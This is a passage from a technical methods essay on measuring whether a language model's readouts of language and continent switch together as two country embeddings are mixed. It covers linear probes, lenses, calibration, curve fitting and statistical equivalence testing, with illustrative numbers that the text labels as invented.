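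The widths also show that the number of layers alone does not determine sharpness. Ouro runs three times as many layers as Qwen but has a much wider transition. The way these models loop may explain part of this. Huginn feeds the processed input back in at the start of every loop. When Wang and Reid replaced that input with another prompt's partway through, the output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when they replaced it after 12 of the 16 loops. If the input is an even mixture of two countries, each loop probably pulls the state back towards the mixture before any sharpening can build up. Ouro doesn't feed its input back in, but each loop partly reconstructs the input's contents, which might have a similar effect.

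The scrambled control is harder to explain, because its transition was narrower than the unscrambled one in both versions of Ouro. Researchers usually add such a control to show that an effect weakens or disappears without the feature of interest. Wang and Reid do not say what they scrambled. If it was the word order of the carrier sentences, then Ouro switches more sharply when the sentence makes no sense, and the switch can hardly depend on understanding it. Until someone clarifies this, the Ouro widths are weak evidence that the model settles on an interpretation of its input. Qwen has the sharpest transition but no published control width, so a country sweep on an ordinary transformer should include its own version with shuffled carrier sentences.

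### Several questions about one mixture

The apples-and-bananas experiment by Marro and colleagues comes closest of these designs to testing several properties, because it uses four questions about each pair of objects. For each question, such as "Can apples be eaten raw?", the team replaced one object's name with the other's in 40 steps and recorded the model's scores for "yes" and "no". Across the six models, 59 per cent of the trials met the equal-token-count requirement.

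The team measured sharpness as the steepest slope of the answer's score, divided by the range of that score over the sweep. A straight line gives 1. The average sharpness was 6.2, with model averages ranging from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi 3. On a logistic curve, a sharpness of 6.2 corresponds to a width of about 0.18. The two Gemma models scored 5.1 and 5.4, close to Llama 3, so the exception that Janiak and colleagues noted with a different measure does not appear here.

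Marro and colleagues present their results as evidence that language models treat their inputs as continuous, while Gurnee and colleagues compare theirs to an all-or-none process. The measurements are compatible because a transformer computes a continuous function, so any jump turns into a slope if the steps are small enough. The two teams' slopes may not differ much.

However, the average slope is a poor guide to how sharply a property switches. On half of the questions, the right answer is the same for both objects, so nothing should switch. The score may then vary only slightly, but dividing that variation by its own small range can make it look steep. Also, in 21 per cent of trials, the score for "yes" or "no" went at least 0.05 beyond the range set by the two endpoints. A logistic curve can't describe these trials well because it always rises or always falls.

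The published analysis doesn't compare the switching points of different questions. The same design would allow this comparison, because the answers to two questions per pair should switch. The answer about a property that only the first object has should go from "yes" to "no", and the answer about a property that only the second has should go from "no" to "yes". But a model biased towards "yes" would switch late on the first question and early on the second, so a gap would appear even if the model had replaced both properties at the same mixture. "Is it in Europe?" and "Do people there speak Portuguese?" avoid this problem, since both answers go from "yes" to "no" as Portugal becomes Argentina.

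A more serious problem is that the four answers come from four prompts with different words before the object, so the hidden state at the object differs too. At the same value of α, the model might interpret the mixed word as apples in one prompt and bananas in another. Putting the question after the mixed word solves this. In "My cousin is moving to ___. Which language do people speak there?", the hidden state at the mixed country is the same whichever question follows. The answer would still depend on how the model processes the question, so it doesn't measure that state directly.

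### What a single curve can hide

Projection share has a different limitation, because it combines everything that distinguishes the two countries. Suppose the difference between the pure states splits into parts at right angles to each other, one for each property. Let w_p be the fraction of the squared distance that belongs to property p, and s_p(α) that property's own progress from 0 to 1. Then

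s(α) = Σ_p w_p s_p(α)

A property that accounts for 4 per cent of the squared distance changes the share by only 0.04 when it switches alone. In the example below, language and continent each account for 4 per cent, and the other 92 per cent switches at α = 0.50.

| α | Share if everything switches at 0.50 | Share if language switches at 0.30 and continent at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
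| 0.40 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Transition point | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Transition width | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the state combines Spanish with Europe for 40 per cent of the sweep, but the transition point and width are the same as in the column where everything switches together. By definition, the width excludes the first and last tenth of the change, so properties this small can switch almost anywhere without affecting it.

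The 4 per cent figure is invented, but small fractions are plausible because the whole J-space part accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in hidden states. Its fraction of the difference between two particular countries could be larger. Even if the curve had a small visible step, we couldn't tell from its height which property caused it.

Projection share also ignores any movement away from the line between the two countries. If a property with fraction w switches alone, the state's distance from that line, relative to the distance between the endpoints, is

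√( w(1 − w) )

For w = 0.04 this is 0.20, five times the change in the share. An experimenter can calculate this distance from the same hidden states, and a clear rise in the middle of the sweep would suggest that the state is not simply jumping from one country to the other. The rise can't show that language and continent are responsible, since a mixture may also push the state off the line for reasons unrelated to either, much as the mixture of apples and bananas turned green.

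The output distance used by Janiak and colleagues has a related weakness. When d(α)/d(1) reaches 1, the output is as far from Portugal's output as Argentina's is, but it could be a different output at the same distance, such as one appropriate to Spain. For their three dissimilar pairs, Janiak and colleagues also tracked the difference in score between the two prompts' top predictions. This difference followed a similar curve, which makes it less likely that the output for those pairs switched to something other than the second prompt's output.

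None of these experiments reports separate transition points for two properties read from the same hidden state in the same sweep, but they do indicate which layers to test. In the model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the suitable layers run from about 38, where the switch is already sharp, to about 92, after which the state mostly serves to predict the next token. In Qwen3.6-27B, Wang and Reid intervened on layers 24 to 48 of 64, which would be a sensible range to start with.

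## Reading several properties from one hidden state

An experimenter needs a separate probe for each property to draw its curve within those layers. All the probes must read the same vector, the hidden state at the mixed country's name in one chosen layer. Otherwise, a gap between two curves could come from a difference in layer or position.

### Choosing the training examples

The training examples are hidden states at unmixed country names, taken from the same layer and position as the sweep. Thirty countries in 40 carrier sentences give 1,200 states, but in effect only 30 examples, because all 40 states for each country share a label. A probe can learn to recognise Chile, for example, and do well on new sentences about it without learning the property. The test set should therefore contain only countries left out of training, including Portugal and Argentina.

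The countries also have to separate language from continent. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used linear probes to test whether models track the hidden state of a random process or only next-token probabilities. In one of the 40 processes, each quantity is a linear function of the other, so no linear probe can tell them apart. The same would happen here if every Spanish-speaking example were in South America and every Portuguese-speaking one in Europe. Spain and Brazil are exceptions, but they are only two countries. English and French offer more examples because many African countries use one or the other, so a sweep from Ireland to Senegal may be easier to set up than one from Portugal to Argentina.

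Both probes also have to work at the chosen layer, but two properties can become readable at different depths. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to track the order of several objects through a series of rearrangements. At each layer they fitted one probe for the current order and another for its parity (whether an even or an odd number of swaps produces it), and tested both on held-out sequences. In one of the two methods the models learned, parity should become readable after a fixed number of layers, while accuracy on the full order should keep rising with depth. At a layer where parity is readable but the full order is not yet reliably so, a sweep would give a clean curve for parity and a noisy one for the order.

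### Finding a direction for each property

A linear probe gives a hidden state h the score z = w·h + b, with weights w and offset b. For the language probe, a positive score means Spanish and a negative score means Portuguese. Experimenters usually find w by logistic regression or difference of means, and the J-lens is a third method.

Logistic regression chooses w and b so that the probability

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

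fits the labels as well as possible. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a flat boundary can nearly always separate a few dozen countries perfectly. Once it does, making the weights larger always improves the fit, and only a penalty on large weights or an early stop to training keeps them finite. The experimenter's settings therefore determine the size of the scores. They can also change the direction of w. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) sets aside a logistic regression probe for truth for this reason, although its training accuracy stayed between 0.980 and 1.000 across four penalty settings.

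Difference of means has no settings. It subtracts the average Portuguese-speaking state from the average Spanish-speaking one:

w = μ_Spanish − μ_Portuguese

The difference between the average hidden states of the Spanish-speaking and Portuguese-speaking examples includes every property that differs on average between the two groups. Suppose 80 per cent of the Spanish-speaking examples and 30 per cent of the Portuguese-speaking ones are South American, and the rest are European. If the effects of language and continent add up in the hidden state, this "language" direction contains half of the full difference between the continents. Giving both languages the same mix of continents prevents this.

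The J-lens scores the words that a hidden state disposes the model to say, and it needs no labelled countries. The experimenter scores the state with the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "Portuguese" and takes the difference, which cancels anything that raises both scores. A word's rank is less suitable because it also depends on every other word in the vocabulary.

Reading "South America" from a hidden state requires a different tool because the phrase has no single-token vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a *template lens* for this case. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write passages that lead up to a given word without using it, and averaged the hidden states at the end of those passages. They subtracted the average for all other words and corrected for the directions in which hidden states vary most. On 126 reasoning prompts, the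 template lens found unspoken concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, while the J-lens did much worse on the longer ones. But the template lens sometimes shows the model's final answer too early, in layers where the J-lens still shows an intermediate step. A country test should use the template lens for both properties, so that a gap between the curves can't come from a difference between lenses.

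It is useful to check whether different methods agree. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of probe using the cosine similarity between their directions. A cosine near 1 means two methods found nearly the same direction, while a value well below 1 means the choice of method could affect the transition point.

### A switch that comes from the probe

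If the hidden state moves in proportion to α, every linear probe's score changes in a straight line from z(0) to z(1), and only the conversion to a probability makes the curve S-shaped. The probability reaches 0.5 at

α = −z(0) / (z(1) − z(0))

A score that runs from −6 to 6 gets there at 0.50, and one that runs from −2 to 10 gets there at 0.17.

The apparent sharpness of the switch is just as arbitrary. The probability goes from 0.1 to 0.9 as the score rises by ln 81, or about 4.39. If the scores run from −6 to 6, this takes 4.39/12 = 0.37 of the sweep. Multiplying all the scores by five, which a weaker penalty on the weights could easily do, cuts that to 0.07 and makes the gradual change look abrupt.

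| α | Probability, score from −6 to 6 | Probability, score from −2 to 10 | Probability, score from −30 to 30 | Rescaled score, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

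The last column shows the remedy, which is to express each score as a share of the distance between its own two ends:

r(α) = (z(α) − z(0)) / (z(1) − z(0))

Multiplying every score by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change this ratio, so the rescaled score doesn't depend on the size of the weights or on the offset. On a straight line, the rescaled score equals α and therefore shows no transition.

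It hardly helps to define the switch as the point where the probability is halfway between its starting and final values, instead of where it crosses 0.5. For the score that runs from −2 to 10, this moves the switch only from 0.17 to 0.19.

A real switch reduces the error without removing it. If the hidden state follows a logistic curve of width W, the score from −2 to 10 crosses zero when the state has moved only a sixth of the way, which happens before the true midpoint by

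W × ln 5 / ln 81 ≈ 0.37 W

For Qwen3.6-27B, with a width of 0.10, the error is about 0.04, or two steps of a 50-step sweep. For Ouro-2.6B, with a width of 0.55, the error is 0.20. Errors of this size could easily make two properties that switch at the same point appear to switch at different points.

Transition points should therefore come from the rescaled score. But this score always runs from 0 to 1, even when the probe barely distinguishes the two countries and rescaling mostly magnifies noise. A trial is usable only if the raw scores at its two ends differ by more than one country's raw scores vary between sentences.

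### When a probability is needed

The rescaled score can't show whether a mixture reads as Spanish and European at the same time. A value of 0.6 means only that the language score has moved 60 per cent of the way to its value for Argentina. Deciding whether the state counts as Spanish requires a cutoff, so the offset has to be right.

The offset can easily be wrong. If three-quarters of the training states are Spanish-speaking, logistic regression tends to add about ln 3, or 1.1, to every score. On a score with a range of 12, this moves the crossing by 0.09.

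Platt scaling, as *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) sets it out, corrects the scores by fitting two numbers on examples that the probe has not seen:

p = σ(a z + b), with a > 0

For example, with a = 1 and b = −4, the score that ran from −2 to 10 now runs from −6 to 6, and its crossing moves from 0.17 to 0.50. Temperature scaling, a common shortcut, fits only a and leaves b at zero. It can correct probabilities that are too extreme, but it can't move the crossing, because σ(az) is 0.5 at z = 0 for any a.

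A probe calibrated on one kind of text may be poorly calibrated on another. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes for the correctness of medical statements in 16 combinations of model and writing style. Platt scaling reduced the average calibration error, the typical gap between the probability a probe assigns and how often it is right, from 0.341 to 0.135, still well above the conventional limit of 0.05. For one model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles, although the probe still tended to rank correct statements above incorrect ones. An experimenter should therefore check the language cutoff separately in each carrier sentence.

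No calibration set can include the mixtures, because nobody knows the right language for a blend of Portugal and Argentina. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses calibrated probes for beliefs about topics such as the locations of cities, and treats its cutoff as specific to one model, one domain and one probe. The same caution seems right here, so it would be sensible to report how long a mismatched stretch, such as Spanish with Europe, lasts under several cutoffs.

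### Has the probe learned the property or the words?

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a *control task*, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same in every sentence. "Chile" might be labelled Portuguese-speaking and "Angola" Spanish-speaking. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

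They tried this on ELMo, an older language model, with probes for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 on the real task but 92.8 on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

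The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a standard check, but two earlier papers criticise them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the hidden states and not only on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, and that more complex probes are better because a simple one may miss information that is present.

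That is a fair point for testing whether a property is present at all. In a sweep, however, a complex probe can turn a gradual change in the hidden state into a step. With a linear probe, any step in the rescaled score must already be in the hidden state.

Testing on unseen countries serves most of the purpose of a control task, since memorised labels are useless for a new country. The probe can still score well by luck. With ten test countries and two equally common languages, guessing gets at least eight right in 5.5 per cent of attempts. The experimenter can shuffle the labels, train and test the probe again, and repeat this many times to find the range of accuracies that arises by chance. The shuffle must keep the same label for all the states from one country. If the 40 states for Chile get different labels, the shuffled task becomes harder to learn than the real one, and the comparison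 makes the real probe look better than it is.

A probe can beat chance without finding a direction that affects the model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested three probe directions by removing each from a model's hidden states. The first had a quality score of 0.632, clearly better than its shuffled-label baseline, and the second scored 0.710, but removing either one did not change the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Removing the third, which scored 0.778, reduced the behaviour by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to set a threshold, but a language probe that is right for six countries in ten is unlikely to give a useful transition point.

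### Overlap between the probes

Two accurate probes may still read partly the same thing. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine between their weight vectors:

cos φ = w_L·w_C / (‖w_L‖ ‖w_C‖)

w_L is the language probe and w_C is the continent probe. If the cosine between them isn't zero, moving the state along one probe's direction also changes the other's score. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls such features entangled and notes that some entanglement may be inherent, as with toxicity and negative sentiment.

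The cosine between two probes should be judged against a baseline. Two random vectors with 2,048 dimensions have a cosine of about 0, give or take 0.02, so even 0.1 is far from chance. But the choice of examples can produce a large cosine. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.26 between six probes for moral themes, and close to zero for six matched probes on other subjects. When all the probes shared one pool of neutral examples, the average was 0.53. Language and continent probes would have the same problem if both contrasted their own countries with the same group of "other" countries.

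A small cosine between two directions can also mislead, because noise in the training data lowers it. *From Stories to Features* (2026), which covers 1,036 concepts, checks for this by estimating each direction twice, from separate halves of the data. The cosine between the two estimates shows how reliable the direction is. For example, if two estimates of the language direction have a cosine of 0.5, two estimates of the continent direction have 0.6, and the language and continent directions have 0.3 with each other, the standard correction for noise raises that 0.3 to 0.3/√(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.55.

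When a probe chooses among many languages at once, the experimenter should compare differences between the class weights, such as the Spanish weights minus the Portuguese ones. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes the angles they make with other directions, even though, as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out, it leaves the probe's output unchanged.

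The obvious remedy for overlap is to remove the shared part from one of the probes:

w_C′ = w_C − (w_C·w_L / ‖w_L‖²) w_L

After this, moving the state along w_L no longer affects the continent score. The choice of which probe to trim is arbitrary, and the trimmed probe needs testing again because it may be less accurate. Its score can also still correlate with the language score across countries, because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) adjusts for this variation when measuring angles between language concepts.

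The direction a probe uses to read a property can differ from the direction in which the hidden state moves when that property changes. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, unless all the vectors have lengths near 1, these two directions can be almost at right angles, and different properties can have almost the same probe direction. Trimming w_L from the continent probe therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe's output will stay the same when the language changes.

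A direct test is to apply the continent probe to Brazil and Argentina, which differ in language but not in continent. The probe's score should hardly change between the two. Spain and Portugal provide a second test.

How far a leak shifts the measured switch point depends on its size. Suppose language switches sharply at 0.40 and continent at 0.60. If 30 per cent of the change in the continent score comes from language, the rescaled score rises to 0.3 at the first switch and to 1 at the second, so its halfway point is still 0.60. If 60 per cent comes from language, the halfway point moves to 0.40, and the two properties seem to switch together. With gradual transitions, even a small leak pulls the two points closer.

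### When two readouts of one property disagree

Even for a single property, the J-lens and a probe can give opposite results. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a JavaScript function after the instruction "Imagine that the following code is written in Python." They then measured the J-lens score for "python" over the code, along with the reading from a difference-of-means probe for Python code. They had removed the probe's J-space part, meaning its components along 25 J-lens vectors. They ran similar tests for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each kind.

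| Input | J-lens score for the property's name | Probe without its J-space part |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to imagine the property | typically up by several standard deviations | within about one standard deviation of baseline |
| Text that really has the property | up in some categories only | up by three to six standard deviations |

Past tense was the clearest case of the reverse pattern. A sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe's score by six standard deviations, but the word "past" still ranked far down in the J-lens.

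The team had removed the J-space part on purpose, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary probe would have ignored the instruction. The experiment also didn't include a sweep, so it can't show that the two readouts switch at different mixtures. Still, the result makes it risky to read language with the J-lens and continent with a probe. A gap between the two curves could come from the difference in readouts, even if both properties switch together within each readout. It is safer to read both properties in both ways and compare language with continent only within one kind of readout.

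The prompt's wording also affects what appears in the J-lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue a passage, "past" never appeared over that passage, but it did when they asked Claude when the events took place. Similarly, "Portuguese" may not appear at all over a sentence about a cousin who is moving. Starting the prompt by asking for both the country's language and its continent should help, and gives one hidden state for both readings.

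### Readouts for mixed and uncertain states

Causal probing, which changes hidden states to see how the output responds, raises a different concern about probes. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, warn that a probe's boundary between two classes may not be the one the model uses. Their method replaces the probe with the model's own scores for the next word. In the country test, the text could continue with "People there speak", and the readout would be the model's score for "Spanish" minus its score for "Portuguese". The readout is zero where the higher-scoring word changes. But it comes from the model's output at a later position in the text, so it complements the probe at the country's name and can't replace it.

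*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) uses separate "validation probes" to measure an intervention's effect on the targeted property and on the others. In a sweep, a second pair of probes, trained on different countries, could show whether a gap between language and continent depends on which probes are used.

Research on graded beliefs studies hidden states that are uncertain between several values, and a mixture of two countries may be such a state. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) trains probes to reproduce a whole probability distribution instead of a single label. A probe for countries could be trained the same way, on texts that give the model mixed clues, with a target such as 70 per cent Spanish. A reading halfway between two countries would then correspond to a known degree of uncertainty, at least in ordinary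 text.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long series of random numbers, from which the model inferred their average and spread. As the average changed from 300 to 700, the hidden states followed a curve. Probes could identify the average with up to 99 per cent accuracy, but a probe trained on one part of the curve worked only on nearby parts. When the team moved a state halfway along the straight line between the states for 300 and 700, the model's predictions centred on 500 but were far too spread out, even though the spread was the same at both ends.

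The team also switched the series abruptly from an average of 300 to one of 700, keeping the spread at 100. The average of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread first widened and took about 300 more numbers and commas to return to normal. Two properties of one belief therefore changed at different speeds. The team saw this in the model's predictions over the course of a text, not in probe scores over a range of mixtures.

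## Locating each transition and testing whether they coincide

Each trial now gives two curves, one for language and one for continent, both read from the same hidden state and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The experimenter has to find each curve's transition point and decide whether the two points differ by more than the measurement error.

### Fitting a curve to each readout

The usual method is to fit the four-parameter logistic to the rescaled score by least squares, separately for each trial and property. The parameters are the end levels y_min and y_max, the steepness β and the transition point α₀. If the readout is flat at both ends of the sweep, y_min and y_max should come out near 0 and 1. The fitting program works by improving an initial guess, so the guess matters. Rahbar's initial guess for α₀ is the point where the readings cross the middle of their range. A logistic's slope at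 its midpoint is β/4 times its range, so four times the measured slope, divided by the range, gives an initial guess for β.

A logistic fits some trials poorly because the curve is fairly straight, as in some of the sweeps in *activation plateaus where and how they emerge*. The fit then puts the transition point near 0.5 for every property, so the transitions would appear to coincide perfectly. The experimenter should exclude these trials by a rule chosen in advance and report their number.

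One such rule compares a line, a logistic and a step by the corrected Akaike criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters:

AICc = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of readings, RSS is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of fitted values, including the size of the noise. The curve with the lowest score is preferred. A sweep of 50 steps has 51 readings, so a logistic (k = 5) scores lower than a line (k = 3) if its RSS is more than about 9 per cent lower. Rahbar prefers a step to a logistic only if the step's score is at least 4 lower. The criterion is best treated as a rule of thumb, because it assumes that errors are random and independent, whereas a model's departures from a logistic are smooth and repeat exactly on every run.

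Del Cul and colleagues tested whether reports of seeing the digit rose faster at the middle delays than at shorter and longer ones. This test doesn't depend on the fitted curve, and it also works for a sweep in α.

A logistic curve also fits poorly when the score overshoots its final value, as in about a fifth of the apples-and-bananas trials, or when it rises in two stages. A continent probe that partly responds to language can produce two stages, which the fitted logistic will merge into one wide slope. Drawing straight lines between neighbouring readings and finding where they cross 0.5 gives a useful second estimate that assumes no particular curve shape. If this estimate differs from the fitted midpoint by more than a step, the logistic is probably the wrong curve. If the readings cross 0.5 more than once, the trial has no single transition point.

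### When the steps are too coarse

A sweep of 50 steps has readings at α = 0.40 and α = 0.42 but none in between. Suppose language switches at 0.412 and continent at 0.418, both very sharply. Both scores are then 0 at 0.40 and 1 at 0.42. Any steep enough logistic with its midpoint well inside that gap fits these readings almost perfectly, so the program can't place the transition within the step. Because the readings are identical for both properties, it returns the same value for each. The properties then appear to switch at the same point, although mixtures between 0.412 and 0.418 read as both Spanish and European.

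The chance of a false tie depends on the true gap d and the step size h. If the switches fall at random relative to the steps, two sharp switches land in the same step with probability

1 − d/h, for d < h

If two transitions are 0.006 apart and the steps are 0.02, both transitions fall within the same step in 70 per cent of trials, and the measured gap is zero. In the other 30 per cent, the measured gap is a full step, so the average is 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006, which equals the true gap. Coarse steps therefore have little effect on the average, but they make it seem that the properties switch together in most trials.

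A second, finer sweep over the step that contains the switch, for example 20 steps of 0.001, locates it more precisely. Repeated halving is faster. The experimenter runs the mixture in the middle of the interval, keeps the half in which the score crosses 0.5, and repeats. Because the model gives the same hidden state every time it runs on the same mixture, seven extra runs narrow an interval of 0.02 to less than 0.0002. Once the switches for language and continent fall in different halves, each needs its own search.

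Experiments on people use a noisier version of this search. *The Emergence of Visual Awareness*, a study of 67 people, adjusted the delay between a target and its mask during the experiment, a procedure called a staircase. It then fitted a separate curve for each feature of the target to find that feature's threshold. This design is a closer precedent for the country test than the masked-digit experiment, which compared two responses to a digit rather than two of its features.

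Fine steps also require enough numerical precision. Rahbar ran the models in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding to this precision leaves many of the mixture's coordinates unchanged after a step of 0.001, so the readout may change in small jumps that come from the rounding. A 32-bit format avoids this problem.

None of this is necessary when the transition is much wider than a step. Qwen3.6-27B's width of 0.10 covers about five steps, so the fitted curve can locate the midpoint to within a fraction of a step.

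With fine enough steps, almost any two properties will show slightly different transition points, because a transformer's hidden state changes continuously with α and two different probes have no reason to cross their midpoints at exactly the same value. It is therefore more useful to compare the gap between the transition points with the transition width. If the gap is larger than the width, language is more than 90 per cent of the way to Spanish before continent is 10 per cent of the way to South America. With a gap of 0.04 and a width of 0.10, the two scores are never that far apart. Midway between the transition points, the property that switches first is 71 per cent of the way through its transition and the other is 29 per cent of the way.

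### Why equal averages prove little

It is arbitrary which country in a pair counts as A. A mixture with 30 per cent Argentina is the same input as one with 70 per cent Portugal, so reversing the order turns a transition point of a into 1 − a. If a coin toss decides the order for each pair, the expected transition point is

(a + (1 − a)) / 2 = 0.5

This holds for every property, whatever happens inside the model. In the invented example below, the large gap between language and continent disappears in the average.

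| Order | Language | Continent | Continent minus language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal to Argentina | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Argentina to Portugal | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Comparing the properties within each trial is necessary but not enough, because the difference changes sign when the order of the two countries is reversed. The experimenter can prevent this with a rule, such as always making the European country A. A positive gap then always means that the language switches first, as when a state reads as Spanish and European. The typical size of the gap, ignoring its sign, is also worth reporting because it doesn't depend on the order.

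Randomly ordering the two countries in each pair can also create a correlation. Suppose both properties switch at 0.60 when a pair is in one order, and so at 0.40 in the other. With many such pairs in random order, both properties switch late in some trials and early in others, even if the carrier sentence has no effect. Subtracting each pair's average from its trials removes this source of correlation. The remaining correlation shows whether a sentence that delays the language switch, compared with other sentences for the same two countries, also delays the continent switch.

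Averaging curves from trials with different thresholds blurs the jump. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) therefore plots the projection share against α measured from each trial's own threshold. This method can't show whether two properties switch at the same point, because shifting each curve to its own threshold makes both cross at zero.

Aligning both curves to a common threshold, such as the projection share's, is not much better. Suppose that in half of the trials, language switches 0.05 before this threshold and continent switches 0.05 after it, and in the other half the order is reversed. Averaged over all trials, both scores rise from 0 to 0.5 at −0.05 and from 0.5 to 1 at +0.05. The two average curves are identical, although the properties switch 0.10 apart in every trial. A histogram of the gap in each trial would show two clusters,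 at −0.10 and +0.10.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter runs each of 16 country pairs in 40 carrier sentences, always with the European country as A. For each of the 640 trials, they calculate the gap, which is the transition point for continent minus the transition point for language.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Largest average gap that counts as "the same", set beforehand | 0.04 either way |
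| Average gap | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation of the 16 pairs' average gaps | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation of the gap over single trials | about 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of each transition point between sentences, within a pair | 0.10 |
| Correlation of the two transition points, within pairs | 0.60 |
| Reliability, language and continent | 0.8 and 0.7 |

The first step is to decide what counts as one independent observation. All 40 trials for Portugal and Argentina use the same two embeddings, and any error the probes make about Portugal affects all of them. The experimenter should therefore average the gap over the 40 sentences and treat the 16 averages as the data. Their mean has a standard error of 0.04/√16 = 0.01. With 16 observations, a 90 per cent interval extends 1.75 standard errors either way:

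0.01 ± 1.75 × 0.01, or about −0.01 to 0.03

The 640 trials are not independent, and they provide only as much information about the average gap as roughly 100 independent trials would. Treating them as independent would give an interval of about 0.004 to 0.016, which would look like firm evidence that language switches first.

The interval from 16 pairs contains zero, but that alone doesn't show that the transition points are equal. With only four pairs and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.06, which also contains zero but includes gaps too large to count as "the same". An *equivalence test* requires the whole 90 per cent interval to lie within the margin set beforehand, here −0.04 to 0.04, as it does for the 16 pairs. This is the same as rejecting, at the 5 per cent level, both the hypothesis that the gap is −0.04 or lower and the hypothesis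 that it is 0.04 or higher.

The result depends on the margin, so the experimenter has to justify it and choose it before seeing the data. A margin of 0.04 is reasonable if the transitions are 0.10 wide, but if they are only 0.02 wide, a gap of 0.04 could mean that one property has switched completely while the other has hardly begun.

The interval applies to new pairs of countries in the same 40 sentences. To cover new sentences too, the experimenter can randomly resample both pairs and sentences, with replacement, thousands of times and recalculate the average gap each time. Pairs that share a country aren't fully independent, so it is best to use each country in only one pair.

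#### Correcting the correlation for noise

Measurement noise lowers the correlation between the two transition points. To correct for this, the experimenter needs the *reliability* of each, meaning how well two measurements of the same transition point correlate. Repeating the run is no help because it gives the same number. A better choice is to train a second language probe on different countries and correlate its transition points with those from the first, then do the same for continent. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the corrected correlation is

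0.60 / √(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.80

The formula assumes that errors in the language measurement are unrelated to errors in the continent measurement. Coarse steps violate this assumption because they round both transition points to the same values. Training both probes on the same few countries also violates it. The correction then overstates the true correlation. It can even produce an impossible correlation above 1, as when reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 turn the same uncorrected 0.60 into 1.10. The uncorrected figure should always appear next to the corrected one.

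Correlations from small samples are also imprecise. The r² of 0.747 between the two thresholds in the masked-digit experiment is a correlation of 0.86, but the degrees of freedom that Del Cul and colleagues report imply only about a dozen participants. Excluding the outlier leaves 11 people, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.55 to 0.96 for the correlation. The slope between the two thresholds was 1.03, so a person whose threshold was 10 milliseconds higher on one measure tended to have one about 10 milliseconds higher on the other. Anyone running a country test should report this slope too, because two transition points can be perfectly correlated even if one moves only half as far as the other.

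#### What happens in single trials

The same numbers show how far the properties are from jumping together. Within a pair, each measured transition point has a variance of 0.10² = 0.010. Multiplying by the reliabilities leaves a true variance of 0.008 for language and 0.007 for continent. Their covariance, which independent noise doesn't change, is 0.60 × 0.010 = 0.006. The variance of the true gap is then

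0.008 + 0.007 − 2 × 0.006 = 0.003

This is a standard deviation of 0.055. If we add the differences between pairs and assume a normal distribution, the true gap exceeds 0.04 in more than half of the trials. In this example, language and continent have the same average transition point, within the margin, and their transition points are strongly correlated, but in most trials they don't switch together.

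If the two properties switched together in every trial, the measured gap would vary only because of noise, and its standard deviation within pairs would be √(0.002 + 0.003) = 0.071. The standard deviation in the example is 0.089. Telling the two values apart requires good estimates of the reliabilities. More accurate probes would help more than additional trials with the same probes.

### One transition point or two

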